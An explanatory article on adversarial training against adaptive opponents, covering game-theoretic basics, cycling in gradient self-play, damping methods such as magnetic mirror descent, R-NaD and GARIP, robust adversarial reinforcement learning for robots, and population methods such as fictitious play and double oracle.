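# Adversarial training against opponents that adapt

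## What changes when the opponent reacts

Adversarial training is a family of machine learning methods in which a learner improves by facing an opponent that tries to make it fail. The learner may be an image classifier, a program that plays Go, or a language model that must refuse harmful requests. The opponent may be a search procedure that looks for inputs the learner gets wrong, another player, or a copy of the learner itself. In the simplest arrangement, the opponent stays fixed while the learner trains. Often, though, the opponent changes as the learner does, and an answer that worked earlier in training stops working.

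Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between a fixed opponent and one that reacts. Suppose a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the opponent plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. If the opponent never changes, the learner should play paper every time. Paper beats rock in 60% of rounds and loses to scissors in 20%, so it earns an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a round, while rock averages 0 and scissors −0.4. No mixture of the three does better than paper alone. If the opponent instead counts the learner's moves and plays whatever beats the most frequent one, it switches to scissors after a few rounds of paper, and the learner then loses one point every round for as long as it keeps playing paper.

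### The basic terms, in one small game

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training changes this rule. "Always paper" and the 0.6/0.2/0.2 mixture are both policies. A frozen opponent keeps the same policy while the learner trains, whereas an adaptive opponent's behavior depends on the learner's policy or past play.

Researchers model play that lasts longer than one round as a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. At each step, the current state and all players' actions determine the rewards and, possibly with some randomness, the next state. For example, rock-paper-scissors played until someone has two wins is a Markov game whose state is the score. A Markov game with only one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a learner finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward.

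The best response to a given opponent policy is the policy that earns most against it, so paper is the best response to the rock-heavy mixture. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each move a third of the time and every possible reply earns 0. This equilibrium requires randomness, which matters in practice. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates this with matching pennies, a similar game with two moves: a learning algorithm that can only hold deterministic policies cannot represent the solution and will cycle through the moves for as long as it trains. Equilibrium play can also earn less than a best response, since it earns 0 against the rock-heavy opponent while paper earns 0.4.

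Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game because one player's gain is always the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a player at least the value of the game, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors, against any opponent. In a general-sum game, one player's gain need not be the other's loss. Suppose both players lose a point whenever they tie. Playing each move a third of the time is still an equilibrium, but each player now loses an average of a third of a point per round, whereas two players who took turns winning would each average 0. Both players benefit from avoiding ties, so an opponent's reactions can now help a player as well as hurt it.

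Exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent gains against a policy, compared with the equilibrium value. The best reply to the 0.6/0.2/0.2 mixture is to always play paper, which wins 0.4 a round, so the mixture's exploitability is 0.4. Always playing paper loses 1 a round to scissors, so its exploitability is 1. A learner that trains against the mixture until it always plays paper is therefore more exploitable than its opponent. It could compromise by playing the equilibrium mixture most of the time and paper in the remaining share ε of rounds. This would earn 0.4ε a round against the frozen opponent but lose ε a round to an opponent that always plays scissors.

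A training log does not show how a policy would do against an opponent that adapts, because it records only how two policies did against each other. Garrido-Merchán works through a game in which two players alternate between two small payoff tables and a reward one step later counts 90% as much. One player's fixed policy collects 6.71 in total against an opponent with fixed habits, although the value of the game is only 4.74. A further calculation on the same example gives that policy −1.26 against a best-responding opponent, so its high score depended on which opponent it faced.

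The last term is non-transitivity, which means that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. The three moves in rock-paper-scissors have this property, and so do the policies "mostly rock", "mostly scissors" and "mostly paper". In such a cycle, a newer policy can beat its predecessor without being better overall. Garrido-Merchán applies the ranking method α-rank to rock-paper-scissors and gets a weight of exactly one third for each move. In a game where one policy beats both others, that policy gets nearly all the weight. A similar calculation on saved versions of a learner can show whether it improved steadily during training or cycled through policies that beat one another.

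### Four kinds of opponent

An opponent can react on several time scales, and each poses a different learning problem. A frozen opponent draws its moves from a fixed probability distribution, so early rounds of training are as informative as recent ones, and the learner can validly average over all of them.

Some opponents adapt within an episode, meaning one complete play of the game. Take a rock-paper-scissors opponent that always plays whatever beats the learner's previous move. Its moves change from round to round, but the same history produces the same reaction in the first episode and in the thousandth. A learner that ignores history can at best break even against it, but one that remembers its own last move can win every round: after playing rock, it expects paper and plays scissors. Another example is tit-for-tat, which won a famous tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma by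 cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, point out that tit-for-tat is a stationary strategy even though it responds to everything the other side does. Garrido-Merchán gives the general result. If the opponent's memory is finite and the learner can see it, the learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose state includes that memory. If the memory is hidden, the process is only partly observable, and the learner has to infer the missing part from play. A learner can also be built to change its behaviour within an episode, based on the history so far, without any change to its network's weights. This is called in-context adaptation.

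An opponent that learns between episodes follows a fixed policy within each one, but its training can change how it responds to the same situation in the next. The learner may notice only that an action no longer earns the reward it used to. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish learners that see only their own reward, those that also see the opponent's actions, those that see its rewards too, and those that know the whole reward function from the start. They also separate slow change, where the opponent's policy shifts by at most a small amount per round, from abrupt change, where it may switch to an entirely different policy. A learner can follow slow change by giving recent rounds more weight, but after an abrupt change, recent rounds may be as misleading as older ones.

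Finally, an opponent may observe the learner's action probabilities and best-respond by picking the most damaging reply. Its reply can therefore change whenever the learner changes its policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the learner's expected score is then the negative of its policy's exploitability: −0.4 for the rock-heavy mixture, −1 for "always paper", and 0 for the equilibrium. In one respect, this opponent is easier to learn against than one that learns between episodes, because the policy the learner needs, the one with the best worst-case score, stays the same throughout training.

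Randomising can protect a learner from an opponent that knows its policy, but not from one that sees its move before choosing. In rock-paper-scissors, the second opponent would win every round. Garrido-Merchán finds the same distinction in robust control, where an adversary disturbs the environment in which the learner acts. A deterministic policy is good enough if the adversary can choose the disturbance after seeing the action, but the best policy is generally random if the adversary must commit first. When the adversary is a neural network, the designer determines which case applies by choosing whether to give it the learner's action as an input.

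### Why a learning opponent breaks ordinary reinforcement learning

In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of moving between states and the rewards do not change over time. The guarantees of the standard algorithms depend on this. Q-learning, for instance, keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state and updates its estimates as it learns. These provably converge to the correct values if the learner tries every action in every state often enough and the environment stays the same.

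The usual way to apply such an algorithm to a game is to treat the opponent as part of the environment. The reward the learner expects for action *a* in state *s* is then an average over the opponent's possible actions *b*:

$$r(s,a)=\sum_b \pi_{\text{opp}}(b\mid s)\,R(s,a,b)$$

Here R is the reward under the rules of the game and π<sub>opp</sub> is the opponent's policy. The probabilities of reaching each next state are averaged in the same way. The guarantees hold while the opponent is frozen, because r(s,a) is then fixed. If the opponent learns, r(s,a) drifts even though the rules stay the same. Paper is worth 0.4 against the rock-heavy mixture, for example, but −0.4 once the opponent learns to play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A learner that averages equal amounts of data from before and after this change estimates paper's value as 0, which is wrong for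 both periods.

This is called non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. Garrido-Merchán treats it as a false assumption in the model rather than a difficulty of implementation. That seems right, because more data or a larger network does not make an average of the opponent's past behavior accurate after the opponent changes. The learner also causes some of those changes. In rock-paper-scissors, the more reliably it plays paper, the more the opponent gains by learning to play scissors, and two players who both update this way can keep cycling through the same strategies. Evaluating the learner afterwards is also harder, since an opponent that reacts would have answered a different policy with different moves. A fair comparison has to account for those moves, as policy regret does.

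Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the known algorithms into five groups by how they deal with an opponent that changes. Some ignore the problem and assume a stationary opponent, as plain Q-learning does. Some continually replace old experience with new. Some prepare for a particular class of opponent, such as one that always tries to minimise the learner's reward. Others build a model of what the opponent is doing and revise it when predictions fail, and the most elaborate assume that the opponent is also modelling them. Each group does worse when its assumption is false. In their example of the first group, a learner in the prisoner's dilemma works out the best response to an opponent that cooperates at random a quarter of the time, but that response is no longer optimal once the opponent switches to tit-for-tat. An algorithm that models its opponent would cope with that switch, but it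 can still fail against an opponent that reasons about the algorithm in turn.

### From image classifiers to games and language models

The term "adversarial training" comes from work on classifiers, where the opponent is a search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. *Wild Patterns* (2017) recounts that attackers got messages past simple spam filters before anyone attacked deep networks this way. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues, and then Christian Szegedy and colleagues, published attacks that used a model's own gradients, which describe how each small change to the input moves the output. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) credits Szegedy's paper with the name "adversarial examples" for images that a network misclassifies after changes too small for a person to see. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) traces adversarial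 training to Szegedy's group, which trained networks on a mixture of clean and altered images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the procedure fast enough to use throughout training and called it "adversarial training". Their attack shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. They continually recomputed the attacks against the current version of the model, so this opponent did react. On handwritten digits, the error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also noted that each update treats the attack as fixed, so the gradient doesn't account for how the adversary will respond to the update. A variant that did account for this response gave weaker results, which they suggested might be because the attacks it allowed were easier to resist.

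Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the whole arrangement into one formula, with roots in the robust optimisation of the statistician Abraham Wald:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image with correct label y drawn from the data 𝒟, and L for the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the alteration δ in the permitted set 𝒮 that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. In practice, the attacker takes several small gradient steps on the image, bringing it back to the permitted set whenever a step takes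 it outside, and the network then trains on the result as if it were ordinary data.

A best-responding opponent chooses the permitted attack that maximizes the network's loss, or one close to it. If even that maximum loss were small, no permitted attack could succeed. Gradient steps find only local maxima, however, so Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The resulting losses were close together, which they took as evidence that much stronger attacks are hard to find with such methods, though this did not rule out isolated ones. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks of 2017 correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits, and 46% of the small colour photographs in a harder set.

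In games the inner maximum is much harder to compute. The opponent's reply is an entire policy for many moves ahead, and finding a good one is a separate training problem, so game programs usually learn against opponents that are also learning. In self-play, the opponent is the learner itself, a copy of it or an earlier version. Arthur Samuel's checkers program already played against itself in 1959. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, counts self-play among the techniques behind AlphaGo's 4–1 victory over the Go professional Lee Sedol in March 2016, and behind later advances in StarCraft and poker. Goodfellow (2017), in a set of slides, distinguishes ordinary machine learning, which looks for a minimum, from adversarial machine learning, which looks for an equilibrium.

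With language models, the opponent writes text. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) first generates increasingly hard pairings of opponent and environment for agents in two-player zero-sum games, then uses an evolutionary search to find prompts that draw undesirable output from a language model. Meta used the second method, Rainbow Teaming, to test and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models. Two parts of the formula are less well defined in this setting. The permitted set grows from a narrow band of pixel changes to nearly anything a person could type, and no correct label settles whether an answer was a failure, so a person or another model has to judge it. The usual measure is therefore the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the defending model fail, as scored by a stated judge. Two such rates can be compared only if both the judges and the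 attackers are comparable.

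## Updating both sides at once: cycles and how to damp them

The simplest way to train two opponents together is to have each improve slightly at every step against the other's current policy. Each player computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to its own parameters helps it most, and both update at the same time. The method is called simultaneous gradient descent-ascent because one player lowers the score while the other raises it. In a zero-sum game, it can move both players away from the equilibrium, even when each player has only one parameter.

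### A game with one number per player

One player picks a number x and wants the score f(x, y) = xy to be small. The other picks y and wants it to be large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, because a player whose number is not zero lets the other push the score as far as it likes. The slope of the score is y in the direction of x, and x in the direction of y, so with step size η the updates are

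$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\,x_t$$

Take η = 0.1 and start at x = 1, y = 0. After one step the pair is at (1, 0.1), after two at (0.99, 0.2) and after three at (0.97, 0.299). The players circle the equilibrium, and a full lap takes about 63 steps. Squaring both updates and adding them makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

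Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005, so the distance grows 1.64-fold in 100 steps and about 145-fold in 1,000. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because the update is always at a right angle to the line joining the players to the equilibrium, and a straight step in that direction always ends farther away.

Probabilities are bounded, so in a game like rock-paper-scissors the policies drift until some moves have almost no probability, and they keep cycling there. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) ran plain gradient self-play on rock-paper-scissors for 5,000 steps. The two final policies had a combined exploitability of 1.999 out of a possible 2, so each was about as easy to beat as a player who always makes the same move.

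Taking turns helps a little. If y moves after x and uses the new value of x, the distance stops growing and stays within about 3% of where it began, but it doesn't shrink over time.

To make it shrink, one can add a pull toward a reference point. Suppose each player also pays a penalty that draws its number toward 0 with strength α:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,(y_t+\alpha x_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\,(x_t-\alpha y_t)$$

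Each step now multiplies the distance by √((1 − ηα)² + η²). With η = 0.1 and α = 0.5, this factor is √0.9125, or about 0.955, so the distance shrinks by about 4.5% a step and only about 1% of it is left after 100 steps. But the pull has to be strong enough for the step size. With the same η and α = 0.05, it roughly balances the outward drift, and the players circle almost indefinitely.

This example is easier than a real game because the reference point happens to be the equilibrium, which a designer normally does not know. If the pull draws x toward 1 instead, the players stop cycling but settle away from the equilibrium, at x = 0.2, y = 0.4. With a weaker pull of 0.1, they settle much nearer the equilibrium, at about (0.01, 0.10), but their distance from that point shrinks by only 0.5% a step.

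### The average policy and the last one

Players who circle an equilibrium are, on average, close to it. In the turn-taking version of the number game, the averages of x and y over 1,000 steps both lie within about 0.02 of zero, even though the last pair is still about as far out as the first. (When both players move at once, with a fixed step size, the outward spiral eventually carries the average away too.)

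Many classical methods for solving games rely on averaging. They use learners that keep their external regret low. External regret is how much worse a learner did than the best fixed policy would have done against the same opponent moves. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game keep this regret low, their average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, which is called average-iterate convergence. Last-iterate convergence is a stronger property, in which the newest policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

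The difference between the average policy and the final one matters because developers usually deploy the last checkpoint of a training run. A learner might spend a third of its training on each of "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". Its average policy would be the equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, but every checkpoint would lose each round to the right reply. Averaging the networks' weights is not a safe solution, because the resulting network may not behave like a mixture of the originals. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that playing the average means drawing one past policy at random before each game and keeping to it until the game ends. Deploying the average therefore requires storing many checkpoints or training another network to imitate the mixture.

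In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved an intermediate guarantee for one policy gradient method. At least one policy reached during training comes close to a regularised equilibrium, the kind of resting point that a pull produces. The result does not identify which policy this is, so a developer relying on it would still have to measure the exploitability of the checkpoints.

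### Anticipating the opponent's next step

Optimistic gradient methods make the last policy converge without any reference point. Where the plain method uses the current gradient g<sub>t</sub>, the optimistic one uses 2g<sub>t</sub> − g<sub>t−1</sub>, which assumes that the gradient will change as much in the next step as it did in the last. In the number game the update for x becomes

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,(2y_t-y_{t-1})$$

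and the update for y changes in the same way. Each player now responds roughly to where the other is about to be, which tilts the step inward. With η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 0.5% a step in the long run, and the players approach the true equilibrium. The same correction works for games given by a payoff table, where a version for probabilities provably converges in the last iterate. It can be slow, however. On random games with ten actions per player, Savcı still measured an exploitability of 0.063 after 5,000 steps.

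### Magnetic mirror descent: a fixed reference

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, turned the pull toward a reference point into a general learning rule called magnetic mirror descent. For policies it reads

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}\,q_t(A)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

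Here q<sub>t</sub>(A) is the value of action A against the opponent's current policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is 0 when they are the same. The formula rewards high-value actions, charges for distance from the reference policy ρ (the "magnet") and charges for moving far in a single step. With a finite set of actions, the solution has a closed form:

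$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\left[\pi_t\,\rho^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

The new policy is a blend of the old one and the reference, tilted toward the actions that currently earn the most. The reference is often the uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability. The pull toward it then acts like a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is.

Against the opponent from the introduction that plays rock 60% of the time, an ordinary learner ends up always playing paper. With a uniform reference and α = 0.5, magnetic mirror descent settles on 61% paper, 27% rock and 12% scissors. With α = 0.1, it plays paper about 98% of the time. When both players learn this way, they converge to a quantal response equilibrium, where each policy is the best response to the other when the score includes the bonus for randomness.

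Sokota and colleagues proved that in one-shot zero-sum games the last policies approach this point exponentially fast, provided the step size is small enough relative to the pull. In the number game, their rule shrinks the distance by 4.3% a step, slightly less than the plain gradient step with a pull does, and the theorem guarantees at least 2.4%. For games with several moves, the proof covers policies written in a form that describes whole sequences of moves. The version that resembles ordinary reinforcement learning applies the rule separately at each decision. It has no convergence proof, but it converged in four small games, including two simplified forms of poker.

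To reach the true Nash equilibrium, the designer can weaken the pull toward the reference policy over time or let the reference trail behind the current policy. Sokota and colleagues tried both, and each variant did about as well as counterfactual regret minimisation or better. That standard method for solving poker-like games keeps regret low at every decision point. An improved version of it, CFR+, was still the strongest overall.

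### References that move

Regularised Nash dynamics, or R-NaD, keeps the pull but replaces the reference with the learner's current policy after every K updates. The number game shows why this removes the error. With a pull of 0.5, the players settle at 0.447 times the reference's distance from the equilibrium. If that point becomes the next reference, the distance shrinks by the same factor again, and after five rounds less than 2% of the original distance remains. DeepNash was trained with R-NaD to play Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces.

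GARIP, which Savcı published in June 2026, uses the running average of the learner's own policies as its reference. For a player with payoff gradient g<sub>t</sub>, it takes an optimistic step and then moves a small fraction β of the way toward the average x̄<sub>t</sub>:

$$x_{t+1/2}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\log x_t+\eta\,(2g_t-g_{t-1})\big),\qquad x_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,x_{t+1/2}+\beta\,\bar{x}_t$$

The softmax function turns the result back into probabilities. Once the players have settled at an equilibrium, the average and current policies coincide, so the pull vanishes and causes no error. A fixed reference lacks this property. In Savcı's experiments, magnetic mirror descent with a uniform reference reached an exploitability of 0.0000 in rock-paper-scissors, where the uniform policy is the equilibrium, but stopped at 0.121 on the random ten-action games, compared with 0.094 for R-NaD and 0.003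 for GARIP. These figures come from each method's default settings, and Savcı found that tuning R-NaD closed the gap.

A moving reference can lag so far behind the learner that it pulls the learner back to an outdated policy. Savcı tested this with neural networks in a zero-sum version of the Coin Game, a small two-player benchmark. GARIP's average was a second copy of the network whose weights moved 1% of the way toward the learner's at each update. R-NaD's snapshot was renewed every 200 updates, which made it on average 100 updates old, the same as GARIP's average. After training, Savcı froze the learner, trained a new opponent against it, and counted the run as collapsed if that opponent earned a positive return. GARIP collapsed in 0 of 40 runs and R-NaD in 10 of 40. Each set of 40 runs used ten random seeds at each of four strengths of the pull toward the reference, although Savcı calls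 them 40 seeds.

| Mean age of the reference, in updates | GARIP runs that collapsed | R-NaD runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 25% |
| 200 | 25% | 47% |
| 400 | 50% | 55% |

The comparison depends heavily on these conditions. Training with a snapshot renewed every 100 updates never collapsed either, and at the standard pull of 0.5 neither method collapsed even with a mean age of 100. Across all the settings Savcı tried, the collapse rates were 25% for GARIP and 32% for R-NaD, a difference within statistical error. These R-NaD runs also kept the pull and renewal period fixed, whereas DeepNash adjusts its regularisation during training. Savcı therefore claims only that GARIP's usual setting is safer than R-NaD's.

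According to Savcı, a learner collapses when its reference is oldest. A snapshot is twice as old just before renewal as it is on average, while the age of a running average stays constant. For a given mean age, a weighted average of past policies has the lowest possible maximum age when its age never changes. This follows mathematically, whereas the claim that the maximum age causes the collapse is based on observations from these runs.

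Savcı also proves that GARIP's last policy converges if the step size is small and the policy starts close enough to an equilibrium in which every action has some probability. Convergence from any starting point is a conjecture, and only for small β. With a larger β, the current policy and its average can meet before they reach the equilibrium and stop there. The largest safe β fell from about 0.2 in games with six actions to 0.02, the default value, in games with twelve. Optimistic steps without any pull solved those games almost exactly.

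Damping therefore helps only in games where play cycles. Savcı also froze policies trained on four board games and measured how often a newly trained opponent beat them. In Connect Four, the new opponent won 79% of games against plain self-play, 44% against R-NaD and 43% against GARIP. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, plain self-play improved steadily without damping. The new opponent won 25% of games against it and 43% against GARIP, so the pull made the learner worse. All of this evidence comes from one independent researcher's experiments with small games and modest networks.

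The guarantees for these methods cover two-player zero-sum games. For games in general, Garrido-Merchán points to impossibility results showing that no "uncoupled" learning rule, in which each player updates without using the others' payoffs, is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium.

### Plain policy gradients against game-theoretic methods

A policy gradient method adjusts a policy directly, in the direction that raises expected reward. The most widely used is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update and can add an entropy bonus. For about a decade, researchers working on games with hidden information considered these methods unsuitable because they can cycle in self-play. They built more elaborate algorithms instead, some based on counterfactual regret minimisation and others on best responses to past policies, as in fictitious play.

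The 2022 experiments by Sokota and colleagues seemed to support that view. In two board games with hidden moves, magnetic mirror descent reliably became less exploitable during training, whereas PPO did not. But the comparison was uneven because they tuned the step size and pull of their own method and left PPO at its default settings, even though both methods limit the size of each update and can favour randomness.

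Rudolph, Sokota and colleagues therefore asked whether PPO had just been run with the wrong settings. They compared three general policy gradient methods (PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) with R-NaD and three algorithms built on game theory. They used five test games, a version of Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, but is still small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Earlier studies had often relied on matches between programs, which can mislead in non-transitive games.

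Rudolph and colleagues tested seven algorithms in five games. For each algorithm in each game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then ran the best five again with ten new seeds each, for a total of 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps. The three policy gradient methods did about equally well, and none of the other four algorithms outperformed them. R-NaD and NFSP, which builds on fictitious play, matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO, which trains best responses to mixtures of its earlier policies, found the equilibrium of one Hex variant on some seeds but did poorly in three other games. ESCHER, which builds on counterfactual regret minimisation, was uncompetitive in all five games.

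So in these games, well-tuned general methods did at least as well as those built on game theory. The settings that work use more entropy regularisation than is normal in single-player problems, which exerts the same kind of pull as in magnetic mirror descent, so the result doesn't support undamped self-play. Rudolph and colleagues also say that they have not established the general claim. Four of their five games resemble one another, and they tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, which have dozens of successors. In preliminary runs, all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps.

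In Savcı's Coin Game results, by contrast, magnetic mirror descent was the worst of five methods and R-NaD was close to the best. The two studies used different games and measures. Savcı also tested the methods at their default settings, with a constant pull, while Rudolph and colleagues searched for good settings for every method. Since a fixed reference works well only if the pull's strength suits the game, the choice of settings may explain much of the disagreement.

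### Robots trained against a disturbing force

Joint training can also be applied to a problem that is not itself a game. A robot controller trained in simulation often fails on a real machine because friction or masses differ slightly from the simulation. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats such errors as extra forces and trains an adversary to apply the most harmful ones. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's, so the two play a zero-sum Markov game. They take turns training, each for a number of updates while the other is frozen, starting with the robot.

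Pinto and colleagues tested this on five simulated machines, including a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. When a cart balancing a pole was already moving fast, for example, the adversary learned to push it further in the same direction, because a push the other way would have helped the cart slow down and steady the pole. Over 50 training runs per task, the robots trained against an adversary earned more on average than ordinary ones on the four harder tasks, even without any disturbance. The best single policies differed less. The best adversarially trained walker scored 5,854 points against 5,418 for the best ordinary one, but the best hoppers scored 3,590 and 3,614 respectively. The adversarially trained robots also coped better with changed masses and friction. As a rough test of exploitability, Pinto and colleagues then froze each robot and trained a new adversary against it.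 The adversarially trained robots again did better, although the new adversary could apply only the same kinds of force as the old one.

Much depends on how strong the adversary is. If it can apply no force, the method is just ordinary training, and if it can apply too much, the robot fails whatever it does and learns little. According to Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller, and too strong an adversary can leave the robot less robust. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) uses entropy regularisation to make the problem easier. At one extreme, the adversary acts purely at random, so training is simple but the resulting policy is less robust.

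Another solution is to change the adversary's task. In *Deep Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Object Disentangling*, Laux, Arenz and colleagues (2020) trained a robot arm to separate two hooked objects. At the start of each episode, the adversary moves the arm for a fixed number of steps and is rewarded more the worse it makes the learner's prospects. The learner then takes over. The adversary can therefore create only difficult situations that the arm can physically reach. When started from new positions, the trained arm separated the objects better than one trained without an adversary.

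Taking turns does not make the training stable. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar found that greedy alternation can easily destabilise even systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, a basic case in control theory. The problem is harder with neural networks, because the score generally lacks the bowl-like shape that convergence proofs rely on. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) reported better results from a method that samples policies instead of searching for a single best one. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (September 2026) still lists instability and poor convergence among adversarial training's known problems.

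Researchers must also choose how long each turn lasts. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, treats simultaneous training as the limiting case in which each side gets one update at a time. Turns this short use data efficiently, but each side faces an opponent that is always changing. In practice, researchers usually give the adversary more updates than the robot. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022), for instance, compares one and three adversary updates per robot update.

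Very long turns cause a different problem. Suppose x and y in the number game must stay between −1 and 1, and each player moves straight to its best response. If x is −1, y moves to −1, then x moves to 1, then y moves to 1, and then x returns to −1. The players jump from corner to corner and never get closer to the equilibrium in the middle. The survey describes the same pattern in robot training, where a robot that trains too long against one frozen adversary overfits to it, forgets how to handle earlier ones, and begins to oscillate.

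## Training against a growing set of past opponents

A learner is less likely to forget how to beat earlier opponents if the developer stores copies of them and keeps using them in training. This set of policies is called a population. Population methods differ mainly in how they divide training games among the stored opponents and in which policies they add.

### Fictitious play

The oldest of these methods is fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951. Each player responds to the other's average play so far:

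1. Start with any policy for each player.
2. Find each player's best response to the opponent's average policy.
3. Mix that response into the player's own average, giving it the same weight as each earlier response, and return to step 2.

Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, write the third step as

$$\pi^{i}_{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}\,\pi^{i}_{k}+\frac{1}{k+1}\,\pi^{i}_{\text{BR}}$$

where π<sub>k</sub><sup>i</sup> is player i's average policy after k rounds and π<sub>BR</sub><sup>i</sup> is the best response to the opponent's average.

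Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both start with rock, then always play the best reply to the other's past moves, staying with their current move when two replies are equally good. They play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on. The newest response is always a single move, but the shares of the three moves over the whole history slowly approach a third each. After 1,000 rounds, a best reply to the average policy still wins about 0.026 points a round.

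In two-player zero-sum games, the average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium. They still converge in generalised weakened fictitious play, where each response may fall short of the best response as long as the shortfall shrinks to zero over time. The weight on each new response must also shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the weights add up to infinity.

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016, applies this idea to games that are too large for exact calculation. Each player has two networks, one for its best response and one for its average policy:

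1. Play games in which each player sometimes uses its best-response network and otherwise its average network.
2. Train the best-response network on these games by reinforcement learning.
3. Store the actions that the best-response network chose, and train the average network to imitate them.
4. Repeat.

The store keeps a random sample of the whole history, so the average network imitates old responses as well as recent ones. After training, the developer deploys the average network and doesn't need to keep any checkpoints.

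Karthikeyan and Pant worked on games with continuous actions, such as steering a racing car. A car may be able to overtake on the left or the right, but a standard reinforcement learning policy has one preferred steering angle with some noise around it, so it can't represent both options. They say such policies often overfit to the opponent's recent behaviour and neglect strategies they met earlier. Karthikeyan and Pant used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action step by step and can represent several distinct options. In simulated racing and pursuit-style games, it converged up to three times faster than their reinforcement learning baselines.

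### Double oracle

Fictitious play gives the replies from every round equal weight, even those that every current opponent can beat. The double oracle method, from a 2003 paper by Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum, instead sets the weights by solving the game among the stored policies. Each player has an oracle, which is a procedure that returns a best response.

1. Give each player a small set of policies.
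2. Make a table of how every stored policy scores against each of the opponent's stored policies.
3. Compute a Nash equilibrium of this smaller game.
4. For each player, search the full game for a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
5. If neither response earns more than the smaller game's equilibrium value, stop. Otherwise, add the responses to the sets and return to step 2.

Here is the whole run for rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock alone:

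| Stored moves | Equilibrium among them | Best response in the full game | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | Any move | 0 |

In the second round, the equilibrium gives rock no weight because paper beats it. Rock stays in the set, though, and is needed again once scissors is added. A learner that had discarded rock would have to rediscover it.

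The method always finishes if the game has finitely many policies and the oracle is exact. A response that earns more than the equilibrium value can't already be in the set, because no stored policy can earn more than that value against the equilibrium. Each round therefore either adds a new policy or ends the search, although in the worst case the method has to add every policy in the game.

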